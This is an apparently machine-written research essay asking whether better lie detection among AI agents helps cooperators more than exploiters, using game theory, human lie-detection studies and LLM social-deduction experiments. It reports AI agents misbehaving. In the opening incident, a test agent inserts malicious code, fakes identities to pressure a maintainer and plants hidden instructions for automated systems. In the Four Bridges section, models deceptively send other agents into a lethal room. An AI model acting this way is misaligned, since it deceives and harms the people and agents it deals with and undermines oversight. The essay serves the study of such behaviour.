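# Deception Detection and Deception in AI Agents: Does Better Lie Detection Favour Cooperators?

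## The question and the argument to be tested

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can send messages, write code and make deals. Most now run on large language models. Some agents deceive the people and other agents they deal with. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an agent on a cybersecurity challenge when the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

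In that case, a person caught the deception. As agents trade, negotiate and share information more, they will also do more of the detecting, and developers can train them to get better at it. Whether developers should do so depends on who gains. Honest agents and cheats can both use the skill, and learning to catch lies may also help an agent tell better ones.

### What counts as deception

Deception is a statement, omission or act meant to give another agent a false belief that serves the deceiver. The best-known form is lying, which means stating something the speaker believes to be false. Manipulation means steering another agent's choice by bypassing or distorting its judgement, with or without a false belief. The AISI incident also included attempts at manipulation. An agent tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that automated systems might pick them up and execute them.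 A coding assistant could obey such an instruction without coming to believe anything false.

Three sales of a used van show how false statements, lies and deception differ. In the first, an agent selling its first van truthfully tells the buyer that no customer has ever returned a van to it. It has deceived the buyer without lying. A second agent quotes the mileage on the odometer, unaware that a previous owner wound it back. Its statement is false, but it has neither lied nor deceived anyone. A third agent knows that the brakes fail in the rain and says nothing. It has not lied, but it has deceived the buyer if it kept quiet so that the buyer would go on assuming the brakes work. The same silence would have been innocent if the agent had believed that the buyer had already read the inspection report.

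A detector is any ability, model or procedure that judges whether a message or an agent is deceptive. The van sales show why no single kind works in every case. A detector that checks statements against the facts would flag the honest seller that gave the wrong mileage and pass the one that boasted about returns. A detector that looks for signs that speakers disbelieve their own words would rightly clear the honest seller, but also the boaster. Neither detector works on the silent seller, because there is no statement to examine.

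The word "meant" is hard to apply to a language model, since it is unclear whether one has intentions at all. Two surveys avoid this problem by defining deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), looks at whether a signal leads its receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the sender. These definitions miss failed attempts. The maintainer refused the code, so on a strict reading no deception took place. It is more useful to keep "meant" and define it by function, so that a message is meant to mislead if the agent's way of reaching its goal depends on someone else believing something false.

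The AISI case passes that test, because the fake identities could only help if the maintainer took them for real people. However, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, may not have thought it was dealing with a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replicated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. That makes it hard to say what the model "believed" in July, but the functional reading does not depend on knowing this. There are also reasons not to generalise from the incident. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers'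 cyber safety filters, and it found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Deceivers' aims are easiest to see in an exchange where both sides can gain but one has to move first, such as a sale in which the buyer pays before the seller delivers. A cooperator is an agent that keeps its side of such an exchange if it expects the other side to do the same. An exploiter gains by getting others to cooperate and then not doing so itself. These are tendencies, and the same model might show either one depending on its training and on who instructs it. They also don't correspond exactly to honesty and dishonesty. A buyer that claims it cannot go above 9,000 dollars when it could pay 10,000 is deceiving the seller, but it may still pay on time, in which case a detector that catches the bluff has not caught an exploiter.

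### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a research programme called Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the abilities that agents would need to improve their joint welfare, including communication. When agents want the same things, communication depends mostly on shared vocabulary, bandwidth and teaching. When their interests are wholly opposed, communication is pointless, because neither side would want to hear any message the other wants to send. Communication is hard when agents could gain from talking but also have a reason to misrepresent. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether agents in that position can detect dishonesty and deception.

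Honest agents lose out when they can't show that they are honest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. A buyer who cannot trust the seller's account of a car's condition does not buy, even if the car is good and both would have gained from the sale. The honest seller would like to reveal the truth but cannot make it credible. If buyers could tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, those sales would go through, and this intuition underlies the hope that lie detection favours cooperators.

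Dafoe and colleagues were more cautious. They write that an agent communicating cooperatively when motives are mixed must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to tell honesty from deception in the messages it receives. They add that the same abilities help with coercive communication. Their candidates for capabilities that are disproportionately useful for cooperation include trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. They don't list an agent's own skill at spotting lies, though they give only examples.

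They offer a fallback argument for capabilities that can help with both cooperation and coercion. If everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel because agents stay in about the same position relative to each other, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They say this is most true of coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another. The argument also assumes that everyone shares in the improvement.

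The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, has built the same worry into its funding policy and its teaching. *Back-fire Risks*, the chapter of its curriculum on unwanted side effects, classes theory of mind as a dual-use capability. Theory of mind is the ability to model what another agent believes, wants and intends. It is dual-use because an agent that understands others well can more easily find agreements with them and also deceive them.

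The curriculum's answer is differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies before risky ones. In its example, the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, as Sandbrink and colleagues note in the announcement of their preprint. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) then developed the idea into a consideration for governing innovation, using low-emission technology as a precedent.

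Lie detection is a harder case than seat belts, which can't be used to build a faster car. A developer might use a lie detector to make a model better at lying, for instance by training the model until the detector stops flagging it. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin presented early work on defining and measuring it in a seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series. The foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, still asks researchers to investigate how far such development is possible.

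Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical and practical attempts to detect lying by AI systems, but say that detection "remains something of an open problem". Much of the attention has gone to AI that deceives people, and they describe deception between AI agents as under-explored. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) lists the use of AI systems to detect deception among countermeasures that all need further work. Both assessments date from early 2025, which is old for this field, and there is newer evidence on how well AI systems deceive. In the experiments of *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), language-model agents played Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority deceives the majority, under conditions that replicated a human game. The results suggest that the models deceive better than people do, at least in a game where lying is part of the rules.

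### Useful to everyone, or more useful to cooperators

A capability has asymmetric benefit if it helps cooperators more than exploiters when both can have it. If *C* is the change in a typical cooperator's payoff once everyone has the capability, and *E* is the change in a typical exploiter's payoff, then asymmetric benefit means that *C* is greater than *E*. This differs from being useful on average, which means that *pC* + (1 − *p*)*E* is greater than zero, where *p* is the share of cooperators in the population.

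Some made-up numbers show that a capability can be useful on average without favouring cooperators, or the reverse. Suppose 80 percent of agents are cooperators. Better planning might give *C* = 1 and *E* = 3, because planning helps with fraud as well as honest work. The average change is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the capability is useful, but it benefits exploiters more than cooperators. A clumsy vetting procedure that slows down every deal might give *C* = −1 and *E* = −4. It favours cooperators in the sense that it hurts them less, but everybody is worse off, and the average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.6. A detector that keeps accusing honest agents could easily have the same effect. Ideally, a detector would make *C* both positive and greater than *E*.

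The gap between *C* and *E* matters even when both are positive, because more successful agents spread. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models become widely used and which disappear. If exploiters gain more from a new capability than cooperators do, people who choose agents by their results will choose more exploiters.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) applies a similar distinction to the design of tests. Diplomacy is a board game of alliances and betrayals, and a skilled player of the standard version probably spends much of their effort deceiving and undermining the others. An AI system can get better at this game without becoming a better partner. The paper therefore introduces a variant in which skilled play is meant to be "differentially globally cooperative", meaning that it should draw more on abilities that promote cooperation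 among all players than on other abilities.

### The four premises

The case for thinking that better detection has asymmetric benefit, and that research on it is therefore worth speeding up, rests on four premises.

1. A usable detector lets an agent avoid deceivers without refusing too many honest partners. This is what puts *C* above zero, since each wrongful refusal throws away a deal that would have benefited both sides. The doubt is that language models may already lie too well for any such detector to exist, if the results from Mafia carry over to trade and negotiation.

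2. Cooperators gain more from the detector than exploiters do, so that *C* exceeds *E*. In the used-car market, honest sellers would get their sales back and dishonest ones would lose theirs. But an exploiter can run the same detector, both to keep clear of other exploiters and to find out which of its targets are bluffing.

3. The data, training and knowledge that build detection do not build deception to the same degree. If they did, each advance would equip both sides, and speeding up the research would have little to recommend it. Both skills appear to draw on theory of mind, and an agent that has learned what gives liars away may also have learned what to leave out of its own lies.

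4. The gain survives the deceivers' adaptation. There is some evidence that evasion has a price: Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, a way of misleading a market with orders that the trader never means to fill, in which the tactic could adapt to get past ever finer detectors but lost force as it did so. They allow that a more sophisticated strategy might still emerge, and spammers and payment fraudsters have had every reason to go looking for one.

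## Detection errors and the cost of suspicion

A detector can miss a deceiver or flag an honest partner. Its hit rate is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags. How often each error happens also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are deceptive.

Suppose an agent deals with 100 partners, 20 of whom are deceivers, and its detector has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. The detector flags 14 of the 20 deceivers and 16 of the 80 honest partners. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though it is much more likely to flag a deceiver than an honest partner. If only 10 of the 100 partners were deceivers, the detector would flag 7 deceivers and 18 honest partners, and almost three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

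Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor guide to whether such a detector is worth using. When 20 of the 100 partners are deceivers, the detector judges 78 partners correctly. An agent that trusted everybody would be right about 80, but the other 20 would cheat it. To choose between using the detector and trusting everybody, the agent has to know how much it loses when a partner cheats it and how much it loses when it turns away an honest partner.

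### What a detector is worth to a cooperator

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a deal in which each side is tempted to cheat. Two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now add an exit: either agent can walk away beforehand, and then both get 2, perhaps by making a safer but less profitable deal elsewhere. Every partner promises to cooperate, and the deceivers among them intend to defect. An agent that takes its partners at their word can expect these payoffs:

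| | Deals with an honest partner | Deals with a deceiver | Walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Exploiter | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The partners are fixed for now, so the deceivers neither change their messages because of the detector nor become more or less common.

A cooperator that walks away from a deceiver gets 2 instead of 0, a saving of 2. If it walks away from an honest partner, it gets 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. A detector therefore changes its average payoff per partner by

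gain = (base rate × hit rate × 2) − (honest share × false alarm rate × 1).

With the detector above and 20 percent deceivers, the gain is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12, a modest improvement on the 2.4 that the cooperator earns by trusting everyone. With 10 percent deceivers, the gain is 0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04, so the cooperator would do better to trust everyone. The cooperator does equally well under either policy when 12.5 percent of partners deceive.

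A cooperator should walk away whenever the chance that its partner is a deceiver is above one in three, because being cheated does it twice as much harm as missing a deal. At a base rate of 20 percent, 14 of the 30 flagged partners (47 percent) are deceivers, so it should walk away from a flagged partner. At 10 percent, only 7 of 25 (28 percent) are, so it should deal with a flagged partner anyway.

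The rule also shows that the formula stops applying when more than a third of all partners deceive, because a cooperator without a detector should then deal with nobody. Honest sellers lose their sales in the used-car market for the same reason. The detector helps here by letting the cooperator trade with unflagged partners. With 50 percent deceivers, the cooperator would average 2.1 with the detector, compared with 2 if it always walked away. Above 57 percent, so many deceivers go undetected that even unflagged partners are a bad risk. The detector is worth most, about 0.33 per partner, when the base rate is one third, where a cooperator without it would do equally well by trading or walking away.

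Each honest partner that the cooperator wrongly refuses also loses, getting 2 instead of 3. In the example with 20 deceivers, the cooperator gains 12 over 100 partners by using the detector, but the 16 honest partners it wrongly refuses lose a total of 16, so honest agents as a group are 4 worse off. Counting the losses on both sides of each wrongful refusal raises the break-even base rate of deceivers from 12.5 to about 22 percent.

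### The same detector in an exploiter's hands

An exploiter with trusting partners has different gains and losses from leaving. Its payoff rises from 1 to 2 if it leaves another exploiter, but falls from 5 to 2 if it leaves an honest partner. If 20 percent of partners are exploiters, acting on the detector's flags would change its average payoff by (0.2 × 0.7 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.2 × 3) = 0.14 − 0.48 = −0.34, so the exploiter would ignore them. Leaving raises its expected payoff only when it is more than 75 percent sure that its partner is another exploiter, and these flags are right 47 percent of the time.

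With 20 percent deceivers, a perfect detector would be worth 0.4 to the cooperator and 0.2 to the exploiter.

Two features of the payoffs produce this asymmetry. A deceiver does more damage to a cooperator, which ends up with 0, than to an exploiter, which has defected as well and still gets 1. And a false alarm costs an exploiter more, because it would have made 5 from the honest partner where a cooperator would have made 3. The cooperator's advantage is

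(base rate × hit rate × (1 − 0)) + (honest share × false alarm rate × (5 − 3)),

which comes to 0.14 + 0.32 = 0.46, the distance between 0.12 and −0.34. Any Prisoner's Dilemma has both features by definition, so the direction of the result does not depend on the particular numbers. Its size does. A perfect detector has no false alarms, which leaves only the first term, and if mutual defection were as bad as being the only one to cooperate, a perfect detector would be worth the same to both agents.

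An exploiter can also do better than ignoring the detector by setting it to flag only blatant cases. With a hit rate of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, the exploiter would gain about 0.01 per partner, while a cooperator with the same setting would gain about 0.10. The cooperator's lead would be larger if the calculation included the victims that exploiters lose once other agents have detectors too.

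All of this assumes that an exploiter uses the detector to avoid other exploiters, but it could use the same insight into other agents to find gullible victims. Suppose 40 of the 80 honest partners are wary, meaning they can tell when a promise is insincere and defect in response. An exploiter that cheats everyone gets only 1 from each wary partner. One that can identify the wary partners will keep its promises to them, for 3 each, and still cheat the other 40 honest partners. That adds 80 over the 100 partners. If it can also recognise the 20 exploiters and walk away from them, it gains another 20. Its total gain is 1.0 per partner, two and a half times what a perfect detector is worth to the cooperator.

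The objection is serious, but it applies to some kinds of detection more than others. A tool that judges whether a promise is sincere does not show who would believe a false one, so it helps a deceiver choose victims only indirectly, for example by revealing that a buyer is lying when it says it will have a van inspected. Theory of mind would help both with judging sincerity and with finding agents who are easy to deceive. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for a narrow lie detector but doubtful for broad skill at reading other agents.

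### How well people detect lies

Unaided people, the most thoroughly studied real lie detectors, are much less accurate than the imaginary detector in these examples. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or aids such as a polygraph. They were right about 54 percent of the time. Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would have given 50 percent. No group in the 292 samples that reported a percentage did better than 73 percent.

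The figure has held up for two decades, and *I Told You So!*, a January 2026 study, still gives it as the accepted one. It also offers a likely explanation. People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, but an earlier review found that nearly three quarters of 158 possible signs had no connection with lying. The content of what people say, such as its detail and consistency, tends to be more revealing, which is mildly encouraging for lie detection among agents that communicate in text.

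Bond and DePaulo's separate figures for lies and truths are more useful than the average. People recognised about 48 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, a hit rate of 0.48 and a false alarm rate of 0.39. In the exit game with 20 percent deceivers, a cooperator that acted on such judgements would lose 0.12 per partner. It would gain only if between 29 and 37 percent of partners were deceivers. Higher stakes lower this range but do not widen it. If a deceiver left the cooperator with −10 instead of 0, the range would be about 6 to 9 percent.

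Being more suspicious does not solve the problem. In the samples where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the experiments differ mainly in how readily judges called something a lie, and much less in how well they distinguished lies from truths. Being readier to call something a lie raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. If both rise by ten percentage points and 20 percent of partners deceive, a cooperator in the exit game loses another 0.04 per partner. Extra suspicion without better discrimination benefits the cooperator only when more than a third of partners deceive.

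Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people are right to be trusting. According to his truth-default theory, first set out at article length in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014), people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Usually they don't even consider that it might be a lie. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of researchers who pose as fellow participants in their own experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so they detect this lie with close to zero accuracy. The 54 percent figure, by contrast, comes from experiments that ask people to look for lies.

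According to Levine, trust is an advantage where most people are honest and being duped does little harm, which he thinks describes most human communication. In the exit game, a cooperator with a poor detector should also believe everyone when the base rate is below one third. Levine also predicts that suspicion improves accuracy on lies and reduces it on truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel in an experiment with equal numbers of each.

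Stel and van Dijk (2021) dispute Levine's account. In *Response*, they defend their finding that distrust made people worse at judging both lies and truths, partly because it led them to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine is sceptical because those behaviours carry almost no information about whether someone is lying, so relying on them could hardly push anyone's accuracy far below chance. If Stel and van Dijk are right, suspicion is even more harmful than the exit game suggests.

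Researchers also disagree about how people judge whether someone is lying. The "adaptive lie detector" account, a rival to Levine's theory, holds that people weigh whatever evidence they have and fall back on the base rate when they have none. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street, who is a proponent of the rival account, concede that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Levine's advice on how to exceed 54 percent accuracy is more useful for designing agents. People do much better when they can check facts, consider motives, draw on what they already know and encourage the speaker to be honest. An agent with access to records could check facts with less effort than a person can.

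### How well language models do

Language models do not reliably share the human tendency to trust. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had the model Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people were lying in 12 experiments. In one of them, as Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, it recognised 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths, a false alarm rate of about 80 percent. In interviews with a realistic proportion of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for people. When it judged people talking about their friends, however, it was too trusting. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so these results do not measure how current models perform, but they show that a model's readiness to suspect can vary widely between settings.

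Several groups have tested models against each other in social deduction games such as Mafia. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two Werewolves among eight players. After every statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive. On average they flagged Werewolves 60.1 percent of the time and ordinary Villagers 49.8 percent. They flagged the Seer, an honest player who secretly learns other players' roles, 61.8 percent of the time. Seers often hold back what they know at first, and the other players took this for deceit. Suspicion of Seers dropped once they revealed their information.

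*WOLF* also shows how a high base rate can make a detector look better than it is. The abstract reports a precision of 71 to 73 percent, meaning that about this share of the flagged statements were deceptive. But speakers labelled 69.4 percent of all their own statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have been almost as precise. The exact values deserve little weight, because Villagers labelled most of their own statements deceptive, which makes it unclear who was honest, and because the abstract and the results give different figures for the number of statements and how often Werewolves deceived.

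If a cooperator in the exit game had to rely on any of these three real detectors at a base rate of 20 percent, it would be better off trusting everyone:

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cooperator's gain at 20% deceivers | Base rates at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 12.5–57% |
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.12 | 29–37% |
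| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment (Markowitz and Levine) | 0.86 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 32–41% |
| Werewolf players judging Werewolves and Villagers (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.16 | 29–39% |

An agent could limit the damage by acting only on its most confident judgements, provided that those are more likely to be correct. In a batch of 30 Mafia games played by DeepSeek models, *MafiaScope* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an honest player was at least 80 percent confident of another player's role. Their confidence averaged 89.6 percent, but they were right 61.4 percent of the time. They also predicted that others suspected them more than two and a half times as often as others actually did.

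Some errors come from how agents use evidence they already have. The game in *QUACK* (2026) has six players, one of them an impostor, and its software can compare what players claim with what happened. Fewer than half of the accusations named the impostor. That is probably still better than chance, since an honest player accusing someone at random would be right one time in five. But 11.5 percent of accusations had no support in anything the accuser had seen or heard, and honest players often failed to vote out an impostor whose statements were demonstrably false.

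Exploiters can take advantage of this. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured how models changed their beliefs after one Werewolf player accused another. The models generally became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. The effect was stronger when they already trusted the accuser, even if that player was on the Werewolves' side. Larger models were better at identifying players' roles, which suggests that detection improves with scale, but they too tended to accept accusations. A deceiver that has earned some trust can therefore direct other agents' suspicion at an honest rival, which in the exit game means raising their false alarm rate.

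### Honest warnings that go unheeded

In social deduction games, some players are told to lie and the rest are warned to expect it. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, studied a game with no assigned liars. Four agents, each running on a different model, start on a platform surrounded by four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents together score 1 each, and three or more score 0. An agent that enters the death room scores −1, as does one that fails to choose. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 to vote for a room. Votes are public and final.

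One agent, the informed agent, learns which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. All four have instructions to maximise their own score, and nobody tells them to deceive. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. If one agent enters the death room and the others take a food room each, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 5. Keeping quiet lowers the group's total by one point but spares the informed agent the risk of having to share a food room.

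Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models in 392 runs, with each model in the informed role 49 times. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 percent of runs. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same developer were no more honest than less capable ones.

The 73 percent figure uses a broad definition of deception that includes leaving others uninformed. In 159 runs, the informed agent proposed the death room to another agent. For example, Claude Opus 5 noted privately that whoever took that room would die, then suggested an even split of one room each that sent another player to its death. In another 122 runs, the informed agent said nothing useful or went along with someone else's plan that put an agent in the death room. Under a narrower definition, silence is deceptive only if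 the agent intends others to stay mistaken. Excluding those 122 runs lowers the rate to 42 percent.

Checking statements against facts would have caught hardly any of this behaviour. Only one run was classified as involving false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Most of these deceivers, like the van seller that keeps quiet about the brakes, let their partners draw the wrong conclusion. A lie detector with an excellent hit rate on false statements could therefore have a very low hit rate on this kind of deception.

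Honest warnings often failed to keep other agents out of the death room. When the informed agent named the room outright, at least one other agent still entered it in 81 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent of all other runs. To find out why, Casey and colleagues looked at the 237 agents that received a warning in the 79 honest runs. About half voiced doubt by rejecting the warning, asking for a justification or questioning its credibility. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44 percent entered the death room, versus 21 percent of the rest.

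This association does not prove that doubt caused agents to enter the death room. The researchers did not assign doubt at random, and a vague warning could have led to both the doubt and the bad choice. They ruled out one alternative, that agents objected because someone's plan had already given them the death room. Only 15 of the 237 agents were in that position, and they voiced doubt less often than the others. The pattern also appears within individual models, which makes it less likely to reflect only differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 entered the death room in 75 percent of cases where it had voiced doubt and 10 percent where it had not, though these percentages come from small numbers of agents.

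The doubters' suspicion was reasonable, because their instructions said that nobody could identify the death room by looking. A player that claimed to know which room it was may well have seemed to want a room for itself. In a related run, one agent gave exactly this reason for dismissing a true warning and announced that it would keep to its plan to take the room it had been warned about.

Casey and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but now all the agents knew that one of them was informed, though not which one. The informed agents' deception fell sharply in six of the eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Among honest runs, the share in which at least one agent entered the death room fell from 88 percent to 0.4 percent (1 run in 229). Clearer warnings may explain some of this drop, since more of the informed agents now named the room outright, but they cannot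 explain most of it, because outright warnings had previously failed in 81 percent of cases.

The agents in this variation had learned one fact about their situation, which made an honest claim to know the death room believable. They had not become better at telling lies from truths. The same fact led the remaining deceivers to make false statements in 42 runs instead of one, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information. Such denials are easier to check than silence, at least for anyone with access to the facts.

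The way an honest agent phrases its warning may also affect whether others believe it. In a further experiment, the researchers used two methods to make a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in the informed role. Both versions were honest in more than 90 percent of runs. With the version that gave longer warnings, only 4 percent of the other agents voiced doubt and none entered the death room. With the version that gave one-line warnings, 37 percent voiced doubt, and at least one agent entered the death room in 22 percent of runs. The versions also differed in other ways, such as how fast they responded, so this is only suggestive evidence that honest agents can reduce false alarms, without better detectors, by giving others more reason to believe them.

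## How liars respond to a detector they know about

In the exit game, deceivers don't change their behaviour when their partners acquire a detector. A deceiver that knows about the detector might lie less, because lying has become riskier, or more, because people are more willing to believe a claim that has passed a detector. Game theorists have worked out when each response benefits the deceiver, using models in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on what the sender tells it.

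Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion models differ in whether the sender can bind itself in advance. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, messages are free and the receiver cannot verify them. The sender learns the facts and then says whatever suits it. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits to a reporting rule before it learns the facts. The rule may include lies, and the receiver knows the rule.

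An AI agent could be in either position. An agent that sends a single message to a stranger is engaged in cheap talk. A model that handles thousands of sales is closer to the sender in Bayesian persuasion, because training has largely fixed its behaviour and buyers can learn from past sales how often its claims are false.

### A seller that lies just often enough

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) adds a detector to the second kind of model. The detector flags each lie with probability *q* and never flags a true statement, and both sides know its accuracy.

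Suppose a seller's agent has 100 vans, 30 sound and 70 faulty. The buyer gains 1 from each sound van it buys and loses 1 from each faulty one, so it buys a van only if the van is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. With no information about individual vans, it would buy none. The seller wants to sell every van.

With no detector, the seller does best by describing all 30 sound vans and 30 faulty ones as sound. A van described as sound then has an even chance of being sound, so the buyer takes it, and the seller sells 60 vans. If the seller lied about one more van, a van described as sound would more likely be faulty, and the buyer would take none of them. The buyer's gains on the sound vans cancel its losses on the faulty ones, so it does no better than if it had ignored the seller.

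If the seller kept to its old rule, a detector with a hit rate of 0.4 would catch 12 of the 30 lies, leaving the buyer 12 ahead. But a claim that passed the detector would then be better than an even bet, so the seller could lie more often. The seller therefore calls 50 faulty vans sound. The detector catches 20 of these lies, 30 get through as before, and the buyer's gain returns to zero.

In general, the seller lies about faulty vans with the frequency *x* that makes undetected lies exactly as common as true claims:

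0.7 × *x* × (1 − *q*) = 0.3, so *x* = 0.3 / (0.7 × (1 − *q*)).

This gives 0.43 at *q* = 0, 0.71 at *q* = 0.4 and 1 at *q* = 0.57. Up to that point, better detection leads to more lying and changes nobody's payoff.

Once *q* passes 0.57, the seller has no more faulty vans to lie about, and the buyer starts to gain. At *q* = 0.8, the seller's best rule is to call 67 of the 70 faulty vans sound and 17 of the 30 sound vans faulty. Calling sound vans faulty loses the seller no sales. The detector flags most of these lies, and the buyer then knows that the van is sound. The few lies it misses make an unflagged van described as faulty as likely to be sound as faulty, so the buyer also takes the three faulty vans that the seller described truthfully. The seller sells 47 vans this way, compared with 44 if it called every van sound.

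| Hit rate | Faulty vans called sound (of 70) | Sound vans called faulty (of 30) | Vans sold | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| 1 | makes no difference | makes no difference | 30 | 30 |

In this model, premise 4 fails completely for weak detectors and holds partly for strong ones. Better detection never helps the lying seller, but over more than half the range it doesn't hurt either. A buyer should therefore pay for a detector only if its hit rate is above the threshold.

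The threshold depends on how many vans are sound. If only 10 in 100 were, the detector would need a hit rate of 0.89 before it helped the buyer, and if 45 were, it would need only 0.18. The threshold also depends on how much the buyer loses on a faulty van. If that loss were twice what a sound van earned, the buyer would need a two-in-three chance that a van was sound, and the threshold with 30 sound vans would rise from 0.57 to 0.79.

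### Getting past a perfect detector

All of this assumes that the seller must call each van either sound or faulty. If the seller can be vague, even a perfect lie detector doesn't help the buyer. The seller can say "this van is either sound or faulty" about the 30 sound vans and 30 of the faulty ones, and admit that the other 40 are faulty. It never lies, the buyer faces the same even odds as before, and the seller sells 60 vans. In the death-room experiments, most of the language models' deception likewise involved no false statements.

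Min and Ederer prove that detection is also useless when there are three or more possible conditions, even if the seller has to be precise. For example, if vans are graded green, amber or red, the seller can describe some green and some red vans as amber. These descriptions are all false, so the detector flags the green and red vans equally often, and a flag doesn't help the buyer tell one from the other.

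A seller may also prefer to say nothing. When most vans are sound, the buyer would buy without a description, just as the cooperator in the exit game trusts everyone when only a few partners deceive. Min and Ederer show that a seller who can stay silent does so in this case, which leaves the detector with nothing to examine.

These results depend on a buyer that knows the seller's rule and accepts even odds. The buyer gains nothing from this arrangement, so it has little reason to accept those odds. Suppose it instead commits first, announcing that it will buy only vans with at least a 60 percent chance of being sound. Without a detector, the seller then does best by lying about 20 faulty vans instead of 30, and the buyer gains 10. With a hit rate of 0.4, the seller lies about 33 vans, 20 of those lies get through, and the buyer again gains 10. A firm buying policy therefore helps this buyer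 more than a mediocre detector does. An AI agent might keep to such a policy more easily than a person would, if its operator can fix the policy in advance and show it to sellers.

### When a caught liar has something to lose

A very weak detector can keep a sender honest if the two sides' interests partly agree. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds a detector to a cheap-talk game in which the receiver wants its action to match the facts and the sender wants a slightly higher action.

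Suppose a maintenance agent tells a fleet owner what share of the repair budget the vans need this year, from 0 to 1. The owner wants to spend exactly that share, and the agent wants the owner to spend 0.1 more. Each side loses the square of the difference between what the owner spends and what that side wants spent. If the agent reports honestly and the owner follows the report, the agent therefore loses 0.1², or 0.01.

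The owner responds harshly to flagged claims, spending nothing if the claim is 0.5 or more and the whole budget if it is lower. Suppose the vans need 0.4 and the agent claims 0.5. If the lie gets through, the agent gets exactly what it wanted. If the detector catches it, spending falls to zero and the agent loses 0.5², or 0.25. The agent's expected loss from lying is therefore 0.25 × *q*, which exceeds what it would lose by being honest once *q* is above 0.04, so a detector that catches only one lie in 20 is enough to deter this lie.

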